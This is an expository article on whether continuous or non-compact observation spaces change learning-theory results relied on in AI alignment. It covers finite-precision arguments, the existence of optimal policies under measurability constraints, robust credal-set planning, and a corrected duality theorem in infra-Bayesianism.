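# Do continuous observations change what learning theory says about AI alignment?

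## The question and the argument from finite precision

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well an agent can predict and act in a world it does not know in advance. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, use its theorems to argue that a best way of acting exists, that a Bayesian predictor's forecasts approach the truth, or that a cautious agent can learn without causing a disaster. Many of these theorems assume that each observation comes from a finite set, and some of them fail when observations form a continuum. Physicists and engineers usually model distance, voltage and temperature as continuous quantities. However, every real sensor has finite precision, which makes the assumption look harmless, and people disagree about whether the failures matter for real agents or only for the mathematics.

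### Agents, environments and histories

A wheeled robot in a corridor has a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. At each time step the robot performs an action (drive forward, stop or back up) and the sensor returns a reading. Learning theorists call the reading an observation, and the set of all possible readings the observation space. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as "forward, 1.20 m; forward, 0.90 m". An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and action, so it covers the corridor, the wheels and the sensor noise together. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, for every history. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, an online primer, also lets both rules depend on the whole past. The robot's past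 readings matter because a single reading of 0.90 m does not show whether the obstacle is getting closer.

Suppose the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, high for progress and zero for a collision. Its total reward is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. A policy's regret in an environment is the highest expected total any policy attains there, minus its own expected total. If the best policy for a corridor has an expected total of 0.90 and the robot's policy has 0.75, the regret is 0.15.

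The robot does not know which corridor it is in. Its hypothesis class is the set of environments that it considers. A Bayesian robot also has a prior, which gives each of these environments a starting probability. Theorists call the problem realizable if the true environment is in the class. This is a strong assumption, because *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points to theorems that imply no agent's class can contain every environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1, that is, as the agent gets more time to explore. Some classes are not learnable. If one end of the corridor leads to a charging station and the other to a staircase, and nothing reveals which is which until the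 robot gets there, no policy does well in both versions of the corridor, because the staircase is a trap, an outcome that the robot cannot undo.

A belief may also leave some probabilities unspecified. If the manufacturer promises only that the sensor misses a glass door at most one time in four, the robot can keep the set of all distributions in which the chance of a miss is between 0 and ¼. This set is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains all mixtures of its members). A set of distributions with both properties is called a credal set. Infra-Bayesianism, a reinforcement learning framework aimed at AI alignment problems, builds its hypotheses from credal sets and evaluates a policy by the worst case they allow.

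### Four observation spaces

The robot's sensor can be idealized in several ways, each with a different observation space. An 8-bit sensor with a range of four metres has 256 possible readings, about 1.6 cm apart, so its observation space is finite. A sensor that counts clock pulses until an echo returns, with no upper limit, can return 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its space is countably infinite. A perfectly precise sensor that reports distance as a fraction of its range can return any number in [0,1]. A perfectly precise position sensor on a track that is infinite in both directions can return any real number.

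The last two spaces are both continua, but only [0,1] is compact. A space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. Any infinite sequence of readings in [0,1] must cluster around at least one point, and that point is itself a possible reading because the interval includes its endpoints. The readings 1, 2, 3, … don't cluster anywhere on the real line or on the pulse counter, so neither space is compact, even though the pulse counter's readings are discrete. A sensor's space of readings can therefore be continuous or non-compact without being both. Compactness depends on which readings count as close to each other, not just on how many there are. The set {0, 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …} is compact, although it is countably infinite like the pulse counter's set of readings.

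| Observation space | Sensor | Continuum? | Compact? | Infinite histories, with finitely many actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 8-bit range finder | no | yes | uncountable, compact |
| Countably infinite | pulse counter without a limit | no | no | uncountable, not compact |
| [0,1] | exact fraction of the range | yes | yes | uncountable, compact |
| Real line | exact position on an endless track | yes | no | uncountable, not compact |

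One can often map an unbounded range into a compact one. The formula d/(1 + d) sends every distance from 0 upwards to a number below 1, and a special reading, "no echo", can stand for 1 itself. But a function of distance stays continuous on the new space only if it approaches a limit as the distance grows, which sin d does not. A theorem about continuous rewards therefore covers fewer rewards after the mapping than before it.

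As the last column of the table shows, a theory with finite observations and an infinite time horizon already contains a set as large as the continuum. If a bumper that reports one bit, contact or no contact, replaces the range finder, the finite histories can still be listed, shortest first, but the infinite ones cannot. Given any list of infinite bit sequences, a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first bit, from the second entry in its second bit, and so on, is not on the list. This is Cantor's diagonal argument, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses for the same purpose. The primer calls an infinite time horizon "arguably the more realistic assumption" for agents in an open world.

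That set is compact if two infinite histories count as close when they agree for a long time. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many share a first step, because only finitely many first steps are possible. Among those, infinitely many share the next step as well, and so on. Picking one history at each stage gives a subsequence that converges to the history made up of all the shared steps. Because of discounting, everything from step T onwards adds at most γᵀ to the total reward, so with γ = 0.99 the rewards after the first thousand steps add less than 0.00005. The total reward over an infinite history is therefore close to the total over a long finite part of it, and the same bound holds for every policy and every environment. The compactness argument still works with [0,1] in place of the bumper, except that the first readings in the subsequence converge instead of being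 identical. It fails for the pulse counter, because a sequence of histories whose first readings are 1, 2, 3, … has no subsequence whose first readings converge.

### The argument at its strongest

A sensor that delivers b bits a step has 2^b possible readings, and over T steps it can produce 2^(bT) different sequences of observations. If the 8-bit range finder takes ten readings a second for an hour, the number of possible sequences has about 86,700 digits. That number is still finite, which makes much of the mathematics trivial. Consider a robot with two actions that acts three times. A deterministic policy fixes one choice at the start, one for each of the 256 possible first readings and one for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of readings, so there are 2^65,793 policies. One of them is at least as good as all the others because there are finitely many, and the proof needs no continuity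 or compactness. Likewise, every function on a finite observation space is continuous, and every probability distribution over 256 readings is a list of 256 numbers. On this argument, a theorem that holds for every finite observation space holds for every robot that anyone will ever build, and a counterexample that needs a continuum does not describe any possible machine.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on agents that may use their whole history, comes closest to defending this position outright. It assumes finite sets of actions and percepts "mostly for simplicity of exposition", but adds that any physical implementation of such an agent "would eventually have this finite structure". It leaves out continuous spaces because, it says, extending the treatment to them is usually a matter of technicalities. It lists these as a countable parameterization of the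 space, or enough structure to give it a countable dense subset, and typically also a limit on how fast the relevant functions can change. That last condition is more than a technicality, because a robot one millimetre from the edge of a staircase has a very different future from a robot one millimetre over it.

The thesis also includes a proposition that rational approximations of rewards are "good enough" for any performance measure. The agent's apparatus can register only such approximations, even if the environment produces arbitrary real numbers. The thesis omits the proof as easy, and it is easy for a discounted total, where an error of at most ε in each reward changes the total by at most (1 − γ)(ε + γε + γ²ε + …) = ε. But the proposition does not hold for every performance measure. Suppose the measure counts the steps on which the reward exceeds ½. If every reward is slightly above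 ½ and is approximated by ½, the count drops from all of the steps to none.

More importantly, the easy proof for rewards does not carry over to observations. A reward enters the total once, with a fixed weight, so a small error in it stays small. The robot uses an observation to choose its next action, so a small error there can have larger effects. Rounding can also discard information the robot needs, so that the latest reading no longer suffices to predict the next one, even though the exact reading did. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, credal sets over a coarser set of states can preserve performance guarantees, but this requires more argument than the fact that sensors are finite.

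Finite precision alone does not make the observation space finite. If a sensor rounds a robot's position on an endless track to the nearest centimetre, the possible readings are all the whole numbers of centimetres, which form an infinite set that is not compact. The argument also needs a limit on the sensor's range. To make the set of histories finite, it needs a limit on the robot's lifetime too, which theorists drop when they choose an infinite horizon. Limited precision replaces the continuum with discrete values, but the space is compact only if the range is also limited, so appealing to precision alone does not answer an objection about compactness.

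### Who defends which side

Most papers choose an observation space with little or no explanation. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* assumes finitely many actions and observations "for simplicity", and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same assumption without giving a reason. Recent papers on agents and continual learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, vary widely in their choices. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), the agent and its environment exchange symbols from two finite sets. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows countable sets. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an example about predicting electricity prices in which each observation is a vector of real numbers. These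 choices seem to be made for convenience. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) does give reasons for using finite states. They avoid "measure-theoretic pathologies" and make it possible to count every bottleneck between agent and world in bits.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) limits the agent's memory rather than its observations. Observations may come from any measurable space, but the agent's internal state may carry at most a fixed amount of information about the history. Someone who insists on continuous observations can therefore still grant that every agent is finite.

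A mild defence of continuous models appears in teaching material from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute. People measure height to the nearest centimetre, but statisticians use continuous random variables, which are an abstraction, because they are often convenient and useful. A defender of finite models can accept all of that. A strong defence comes from outside alignment research, in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013). In it, a statistician wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on [0,1] from samples known only up to a resolution δ. The statistician has settled only part of the prior, the joint distribution of the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ), and many complete priors agree with that part. As δ goes to zero, the lowest and highest posterior means among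 these priors approach 0 and 1, however large k is and however many samples there are.

They call this behaviour inherent to Bayesian inference under finite information in continuous spaces "(or their discretizations)". The parenthesis makes their result relevant to the dispute, because the behaviour appears at a fine enough finite resolution and does not require an infinitely precise instrument. In the abstract of their shorter *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan write that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but could be brittle for continuous systems and their discretizations. These claims are compatible if the robustness weakens as the bins get narrower, even though a discretization of [0,1] has finitely many outcomes. The result concerns the worst prior in a large set, so it does not show that a statistician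 with one fully specified prior will go wrong.

The thesis and the brittleness papers do not respond to each other, and there is no known direct exchange between the two positions. The debate described here is reconstructed from what theorists assume in practice and the few sentences in which they give a reason.

### What a change of encoding settles

If two observation spaces differ only in the names of their elements, a theorem about one should hold for the other. Relabelling the readings might therefore resolve the dispute.

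The idea works for a large class of theorems. A distribution on an uncountable space cannot be described by giving each reading its own positive probability, because, as TsviBT notes in *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large*, at most countably many outcomes can have one. Probability theory instead assigns probabilities to measurable sets, which are the intervals and everything that can be built from them by complements and countable unions. A Polish space is a space with a complete metric and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. If we ignore everything about it except its measurable sets, we have a standard Borel space. Any two uncountable standard Borel spaces can be matched one to one so that measurable sets correspond to measurable sets in both directions. Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?*,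 lists the interval [0,1], the space of d real coordinates, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space and the Cantor set as spaces that match in this way. The Cantor set is in effect the set of infinite bit sequences, so a single exact distance reading has the same measurable structure as an endless record from the one-bit bumper.

Suppose an engineer relabels the robot's readings with such a matching. Each environment and policy then has a counterpart defined on the new labels. The probabilities and rewards don't change, so the regrets don't either. Therefore, a theorem stated only in terms of measurable sets, probabilities and expectations holds for the real line if it holds for [0,1].

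A matching of this kind need not keep nearby points close together. For example, a robot with a second exact sensor, pointing sideways, could merge the two readings into one number by alternating their binary digits, so that 0.a₁a₂… and 0.b₁b₂… become 0.a₁b₁a₂b₂…. If the side reading is 0, a front reading of exactly ½ has the digits 0.1000… and the merged number is ½. A front reading just below ½ begins 0.0111…, and the merged number, 0.00101010…, is close to 1/6. Two almost equal front readings therefore give merged numbers about a third of the scale apart. Pestov notes that such matchings may be discontinuous at every point. They need not preserve compactness either, since [0,1] is compact and the real line, which matches it, is not.

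Recoding can also slow learning. Pestov studies the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a new case by majority vote among the k most similar known cases. On the real line, its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever the distribution. Pestov proves that this remains true after recoding, with distances measured between the recoded values. This guarantee covers only the limit, and *Borel Isomorphic Dimensionality Reduction of Data and Supervised Learning* (2013) points out that the error at any given sample size may rise. In Pestov's trials on four small standard datasets, merging all the coordinates into one by alternating their digits lowered accuracy from 96% to 93% on one dataset and from about 90% to 65% on another.

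Recoding also cannot turn a continuum of readings into 256, because no one-to-one matching between the two sets exists. The engineer could send one exact reading as a stream of bits, one per step, but the stream never ends, so the robot has to act before it has the full reading. That is a different decision problem from one in which the robot knows the exact distance before it acts.

### Three tests

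Any result that holds for finite observation spaces and fails for some infinite one raises the same three questions.

The pulse counter and the interval [0,1] can show whether the failure comes from continuity or from lack of compactness. The counter's readings are discrete but unbounded, so if the theorem already fails there, precision is not the cause, and limiting the range may repair it. Limiting the range won't help if the theorem fails on [0,1], which is already bounded. The brittleness example uses [0,1], so its brittleness does not come from an unbounded range.

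The finite-precision argument looks strong when the failure disappears at every finite resolution. If all distance readings in [0,1] are equally likely, each exact reading has probability zero, but rounding the readings into bins of width δ gives each bin probability δ. A failure that arises only because the robot has observed something of probability zero therefore disappears for every δ above zero.

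The question is whether the finite guarantee is *uniform in the resolution*, meaning that its constants stay bounded as δ goes to zero. Suppose the robot learns separately for each bin whether to brake, and has at most one collision per bin while learning. The guarantee is then at most 256 collisions for an 8-bit sensor, 65,536 for a 16-bit sensor, and about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit sensor. Each bound is a correct theorem about a finite agent, but the guarantee gets worse as the sensor gets better. Suppose instead that the reward for each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the robot makes a single choice with no later consequences. If it picks the action that is best at the middle of the bin, it loses at most Lδ, so a finer sensor can only improve the guarantee. Both robots have a guarantee because their readings are finite, but only the one that relies on smooth rewards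 remains useful when the sensor is very fine.

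## Whether an optimal policy exists

Regret compares a policy with the best that any policy can do in the same environment. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* makes the comparison with an optimal policy, which assumes that one exists, but sometimes none does. For example, if a robot may choose any speed below 1 and its reward equals its speed, a slightly faster policy always earns more, and no policy reaches the upper limit of 1. One can still measure regret against that limit, but then even a robot that knows its environment perfectly has some regret.

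### The proof for finitely many readings

The primer proves that an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many actions and observations. The finite histories can then be put in a single list, so a policy is a list of action probabilities with one entry for each history. Two policies count as close when they nearly agree on a long initial stretch of the list. If the robot has three actions, the possible values of each entry form a triangle, which is closed and bounded and therefore compact. The space of policies is then compact for the same reason as the space of infinite histories: any sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges at every entry. This is a special case of Tychonoff's theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact.

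The expected total reward also has to change continuously with the policy. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the expected reward over the first T steps is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities. Later rewards add at most γᵀ, which is negligible when T is large, so a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the total. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists.

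An optimal policy can also be deterministic. A robot that randomizes could toss all its coins before it starts, one for every history, and the results would determine a deterministic policy. The randomized policy's expected total reward is an average over the deterministic policies that the tosses could produce, so it can't exceed the expected total reward of the best deterministic policy.

The proof still works for the pulse counter because its finite histories are countable, so they can still be listed. The polynomial becomes an infinite sum, but when there are finitely many actions, a single finite set of histories has almost all the probability under every policy.

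### Exact readings

When readings can take any value in [0,1], the set of histories is uncountable and the compactness step fails. Suppose the robot sees one exact reading and then either drives or brakes. Let the nth policy brake exactly when the nth binary digit of the reading is 1. For any subsequence of these policies, there is a reading whose digits at the corresponding positions alternate between 0 and 1. At that reading, the policies in the subsequence alternate between driving and braking, so no subsequence converges at every reading.

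With uncountably many possible readings, Tychonoff's theorem still makes the space of policies compact in the product topology, but the proof fails because the expected total is not continuous on that space. Closeness in this topology only means near agreement on some finite set of readings. For example, a policy that brakes on a thousand listed readings and drives on all others agrees with "always brake" on the whole list. But if the readings have a probability density, that policy almost surely drives, so its expected total is the same as that of a robot that never brakes.

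A policy must also be measurable, because otherwise the chance that the robot brakes may have no definite value. Mathematicians call the measurable sets introduced earlier Borel sets. With finitely many actions, a deterministic policy is measurable, or Borel, if the histories at which it takes each action form a Borel set. A limit of Borel policies in Tychonoff's sense need not be Borel.

Dynamic programming avoids the space of policies and chooses the action at one history at a time. Let V(h) be the highest expected total from history h onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

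V(h) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) r(h,a) + γ E V(h′)],

where r(h,a) is the expected immediate reward and h′ is the history after the next reading. Suppose someone starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, their successors differ by at most γd. Repeating the step therefore leads from any bounded guess to the same function, which solves the equation.

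With finitely many actions, every step preserves measurability, because the maximum of finitely many Borel functions is Borel. The limit is also Borel. We get a policy by numbering the actions and choosing, at each history, the lowest-numbered action that attains the maximum. The histories at which this rule selects a given action form a Borel set, so the choice is measurable. Light's *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves that an optimal policy exists when rewards are bounded and discounted, provided that the right-hand side and the choice of maximizing action are both measurable. Light's theorem concerns states, but the whole history can serve as the state. Researchers usually credit the result for finitely many actions to David Blackwell's *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965).

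A robot that can drive forward, stop or back up therefore has a deterministic optimal policy even if its readings are exact. This holds on the endless track as well as on [0,1], since the dynamic programming proof uses only measurable sets and expectations. The original proof required the whole policy space to be compact, while dynamic programming requires only that a best action exist at each history.

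### A continuum of actions

Blackwell also found an example in which measurability fails, and Light presents it. Readings and actions both range over [0,1]. The example uses a Borel set B in the unit square whose projection E onto the axis of readings is not Borel. The robot sees a reading s, chooses an action a, and receives reward 1 if (s,a) lies in B and 0 otherwise. A reading belongs to E exactly when some action earns reward 1, so the highest attainable reward is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. This function of the reading is not Borel because E is not.

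So no Borel policy is nearly optimal at every reading. The readings at which a given Borel policy has a positive chance of success form a Borel set inside E. Since E is not Borel, this set leaves out at least one reading in E, where the policy earns 0 although some action would earn 1. This cannot happen with finitely or countably many actions, because E would then be a countable union of Borel sets, one for each action, and so a Borel set. Yu (2022) notes in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* that if the permitted actions depend on the state, there may be no Borel policy at all.

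The failure disappears once the readings have a fixed probability distribution. Bertsekas and Shreve explain in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* that, for every such distribution, some Borel policy is nearly optimal at almost every reading. From a single known starting point, Borel policies do as well as those in the larger class described below, so regret in one known environment is unaffected.

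The problem can still arise when a robot has to learn which environment it is in. In one example, the hypothesis class has one environment for each first reading s, and the first action a sets all later rewards to 1 if (s,a) lies in B and to 0 otherwise. Each environment on its own has an optimal policy that repeats a single action, but every Borel policy has regret 1 in at least one environment.

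Shreve and Bertsekas solve this problem in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978) by allowing a larger class of policies, the universally measurable ones. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set, which may depend on the distribution, only by a set of probability zero. Such a set therefore has a definite probability under every distribution, so expected rewards still make sense. Projections of Borel sets, called analytic sets, are universally measurable, and E is such a projection.

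A selection theorem then guarantees that, for any chosen ε, a universally measurable policy picks a best action wherever one exists and comes within ε of the upper limit elsewhere. *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2012) states the theorem for costs, but it applies equally to rewards. In Blackwell's example, this policy earns 1 at every reading in E. The robot that must stay below speed 1 has no best action, so it still has only nearly optimal policies.

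Additional assumptions can also rule out the example. Light lists a standard case in which an optimal Borel policy exists: the permitted actions form a compact set, the rewards are bounded and continuous, and the distribution of the next state changes continuously with the state and action. A robot with a continuous steering angle may satisfy these conditions, but a sharp edge in its surroundings, such as a staircase, can violate them. Bertsekas prefers universally measurable policies because continuity assumptions can be restrictive or hard to verify.

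For bounded, discounted Borel rewards, the table shows the strongest general guarantee for a policy that must do well at every history.

| Readings | Finitely many actions | Countably many actions | Continuum of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite or countable | optimal | nearly optimal | nearly optimal |
| Continuum | optimal and Borel | nearly optimal and Borel | nearly optimal and universally measurable |

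On the three tests, this result favours the finite-precision side. The compactness of the observation space makes no difference, because with finitely many actions an optimal policy exists even for the pulse counter and the real line. Having infinitely many actions can rule out an optimal policy even without a sensor, while Blackwell's example needs a continuum of both readings and actions. Rounding the readings to any resolution δ removes the problem in his example, because every set of bins is measurable. Rounding the actions to a finite set as well guarantees an exact optimum. The existence claim contains no constant that could grow as δ shrinks, but how much reward the robot loses by rounding depends on the environment.

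### The worst case over a credal set

A robot with a credal set may want the policy with the highest worst-case total. If states and actions are finite, the existence proof still works with upper semicontinuity in place of continuity. Each environment gives an expected total that is continuous in the policy. The lowest of infinitely many such totals may not be continuous, but it is upper semicontinuous, which means that when a sequence of policies converges, the value at the limit is at least the limit superior of the values along the sequence. An upper semicontinuous function on a compact space attains its maximum. Grand-Clément uses this argument to prove that an optimal policy exists for any set of transition probabilities, compact or not.

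The step from randomized to deterministic policies no longer works. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent repeatedly returns to a junction where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but it doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows the right action gets 0.474, and one that tosses a coin on every visit gets an expected total of 0.237. If the agent tosses a coin only on the first visit, then uses what it learned, its worst-case expected total is 0.429. A deterministic policy can guarantee at most 0.384, because its first choice is wrong in one of the two possible environments.

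For continuous observations, several theorems assume that an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution separately at each step, which allows dynamic programming to be used. *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (2022) first finds a best action and a worst distribution for a single step, then chains the steps together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) obtains a measurable policy in a similar way. Both use Berge's maximum theorem, which requires continuity and compact sets of choices. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) instead assumes conditions that guarantee an optimal policy.

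Without continuity, finitely many actions no longer guarantee a Borel value function, because the adversary may choose from a continuum of distributions. The readings at which the adversary can push the total below some number c form a projection, like E in Blackwell's example. If the credal sets depend on the history in a Borel way, universally measurable policies still solve the problem. The robot's value is below c exactly when the adversary can push the total below c for every action. The set of readings where this happens is a finite intersection of analytic sets, so it is also analytic and dynamic programming can continue.

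If the robot also has a continuum of actions, the relevant readings are those for which some action is good enough against every distribution in the set. The set of these readings is a projection of the complement of a projection, and the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether all such sets are universally measurable. Yu proves an existence result for a class of worst-case problems by adding the axiom of analytic determinacy and assuming an absolute continuity condition on the distributions of the controller's observations. Yu knows of no earlier result of this kind.

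The adversary may instead choose one environment at the start and keep it. For this case, Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, recover a compact policy space. They assume that all the distributions of readings have densities with respect to common reference measures, and they count two policies as close if they behave similarly on average over the readings. Under this definition, the policies that brake on the nth binary digit converge to a policy that tosses a fair coin at every reading. With finitely many actions, the remaining continuity conditions hold automatically. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that an optimal policy exists over a finite horizon when the adversary pays a penalty for departing from a prior. They treat the worst case without a penalty only as a limit, but their compactness result implies that an optimal policy exists there too, by the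 same argument as for finite states.

Some ordinary credal sets have no common reference measure. If a manufacturer promises only that a reading lies within a centimetre of the true distance, then for each number in that range the credal set contains a distribution concentrated on that number. A common reference measure would have to give every one of these numbers positive weight, which it cannot do because there are uncountably many. For such a set, none of the theorems above establishes that an exactly optimal policy exists when the adversary chooses once and the readings are exact, even if there are only finitely many actions.

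From a fixed start, that gap concerns only exact optimality. Rewards are bounded, so the policies' worst-case totals have a least upper bound, and for every ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of it. Compactness of the credal set does matter for a separate question, whether the set contains a worst environment for a given policy. Grand-Clément finds the best policy without assuming compactness, but assumes it to show that some environment in the set attains the worst case.

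## Sets of beliefs over spaces that are not compact

A credal set gives every reward function a worst-case expected value, and these values can determine the set. Suppose the robot whose sensor misses a glass door at most one time in four receives reward f(seen) if the sensor detects the door and f(missed) if it does not. The worst-case expected value is the smaller of f(seen) and ¾ f(seen) + ¼ f(missed). These values are enough to recover the manufacturer's promise that the sensor misses at most one time in four. The function that is 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss has the worst-case value ¾, so every distribution in the set gives a detection a probability of at least ¾.

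Infra-Bayesianism relies on a general theorem of this kind, which lets theorists treat a belief either as a set or as a rule for computing worst-case values. A short list of properties guarantees that such a rule comes from a set when the space is compact. The space of the pulse counter's readings is not compact, so the same list is not enough, and the proof for non-compact spaces that the theory's developers published in 2020 had a gap at this point.

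### Two descriptions of a belief

An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of pairs (m, b). The first entry, m, is a measure, which gives weights to sets of outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the total weight need not be 1. The second entry, b, is a constant of at least zero, which stands for reward that the agent gets whatever happens. The worst-case value of a reward function f is

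ψ(f) = inf (∫ f dm + b),

where inf is the greatest lower bound over all pairs in the set. A rule such as ψ, which turns a function into a number, is called a functional.

Different sets can produce the same functional. For example, adding a pair with the same measure as an existing pair and a larger constant does not change the worst case. Theorists therefore use the largest set for each functional, which is closed, convex and contains (m, b + c) whenever it contains (m, b) and c is positive. If the space is compact and the set gives the constant functions 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1, the set is an infradistribution. A credal set is the special case in which the pairs that determine the functional have measures of total weight 1 and constant 0.

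The functional of an infradistribution has four properties:

- It is monotone: if f is nowhere larger than g, then ψ(f) ≤ ψ(g).
- It is concave: ψ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(g) for every p between 0 and 1.
- It is Lipschitz: if f and g differ by at most d everywhere, then ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by at most Kd, for some constant K. For a credal set K is 1.
- It is normalized: ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1.

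Concavity holds because an adversary can pick one pair against f and another against g, but must pick a single pair against a mixture of the two. With a single probability distribution, the adversary has no choice, so the functional is linear.

On a compact metric space, the converse also holds, so every functional ψ on the continuous functions that has these four properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. The developers call this Legendre–Fenchel duality. The infradistribution is the set of all pairs (m, b) for which ∫ f dm + b is at least ψ(f) for every continuous f. Since ψ is concave, some hyperplane touches its graph from above at each f. A hyperplane consists of a linear functional and a constant. On a compact space, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions is integration against a measure, possibly with negative weights, and monotonicity rules out the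 negative weights. Each touching hyperplane is therefore a pair (m, b) in the set, and the minimum of ∫ f dm + b over the set is exactly ψ(f).

The theory's first version covered only functions with values between 0 and 1. Its largest set therefore also contains pairs with some negative weights, if the constant offsets them. For example, a weight of −0.2 on one reading and a constant of 0.2 together add 0.2 × (1 − f), where f is the function's value at that reading. This is never negative, so including such a pair does not change any worst case. The 2020 version covers all bounded continuous functions. No constant can offset a negative weight for all of them, so its pairs contain only ordinary measures.

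The first version also required a compact metric space. The 2020 version allows any Polish space, so it covers the pulse counter and the endless track, along with their infinite histories.

### A belief about arbitrarily large readings

On the pulse counter's readings 0, 1, 2, …, consider the functional

ψ(f) = liminf f(n),

the lowest value that f keeps returning to, or keeps coming close to, as n grows. If f is 1 at even numbers and 0 at odd numbers, ψ(f) is 0. A robot with this belief is certain that the count will exceed any number one cares to name, and otherwise assumes the worst.

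The functional has all four properties. Raising f cannot lower its limit inferior. The limit inferior of a mixture is at least the mixture of the two limits inferior. If two functions differ by at most d, so do their limits inferior, so K is 1. The limits inferior of the constant functions 0 and 1 are 0 and 1.

However, no set of pairs produces this functional. Let fₙ be the function that is 0 on the readings from 0 to n and 1 on all later readings. Each fₙ is eventually 1, so ψ(fₙ) = 1. Suppose some set of pairs produced ψ. Since ψ(0) = 0, the set contains a pair (m, b) with b below 0.1. The total weight of m is finite, so the weight m gives to readings above n shrinks to zero as n grows. For large enough n, this weight is also below 0.1, so the pair gives fₙ a value below 0.2. The worst case over the set is then also below 0.2, which contradicts ψ(fₙ) = 1.

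The functions fₙ decrease towards the constant 0 at every reading, while their values under ψ stay at 1. The repaired theorem rules this out by requiring continuity from above, which means that if bounded continuous functions decrease at every point to a continuous limit, their values under ψ must decrease to the value of the limit. The full condition applies to any family of functions in which every two members have a third member below both, not just to sequences. A monotone, concave functional with K = 1 and ψ(0) ≥ 0 comes from a set of pairs if and only if it satisfies this condition.

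On a compact space this condition always holds. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions on a compact space that decrease at every point to a continuous limit also converge uniformly, meaning that their largest distance from the limit goes to zero. The Lipschitz property then implies that the values of ψ converge to its value at the limit. On the pulse counter, the largest distance between fₙ and 0 is always 1, so the Lipschitz property does not guarantee that ψ(fₙ) converges to ψ(0).

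The developer who wrote the 2020 proof later explained that it used the wrong topology on the space of functions, meaning the wrong rule for which functions count as close. It treated functions as close when their largest difference is small. On a non-compact space, that choice makes some linear functionals continuous although they are not integrals against any measure, so a touching hyperplane need not correspond to a pair. The suitable choice is the strict topology, which the developer had not heard of when writing the proof. The developer announced the corrected results and offered to send the 115 pages of proofs on request.

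The counterexample shows that the first four conditions in the 2020 definition of an infradistribution are too weak outside compact spaces, and that the published argument did not establish what it claimed. It does not show that an infradistribution in the 2020 sense can lack a corresponding set, because the limit inferior violates the definition's fifth condition, compact almost-support.

### Compact almost-support

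Any single probability distribution on a Polish space has almost all its probability on some compact set. For example, a distribution on the pulse counter gives at least 99% of its probability to some finite set of readings. Compact almost-support is a similar condition on a whole belief. In the 2020 version, for every ε > 0 there must be a compact set C such that, whenever two functions agree on C and differ by at most d elsewhere, their worst-case values differ by at most εd. The limit inferior fails this condition because the compact sets of counter readings are the finite ones, and for any finite set, some fₙ is 0 on the whole set but has a worst-case value of 1.

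The corrected theory weakens the condition by letting C depend on the size of the functions as well as on ε. Suppose an adversary can move the counter to any reading n but must give the robot n units of reward. The worst-case value is then inf (f(n) + n). If f stays between −B and B, the adversary gains nothing from readings above 2B, so a finite set of readings determines the value. No single finite set works for every B, because a large enough penalty at a distant reading outweighs the reward the adversary must give to reach it. This belief therefore meets the corrected condition but not the one from 2020.

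The corrected condition is equivalent to continuity in the strict topology. A sequence of functions converges strictly if one bound holds for all of them and they converge uniformly on every compact set. Functions fₙ converge strictly to f exactly when, for every sequence of distributions μₙ converging to a distribution μ, the expectation of fₙ under μₙ converges to the expectation of f under μ. Here, μₙ converges to μ if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under μₙ converges to its expectation under μ.

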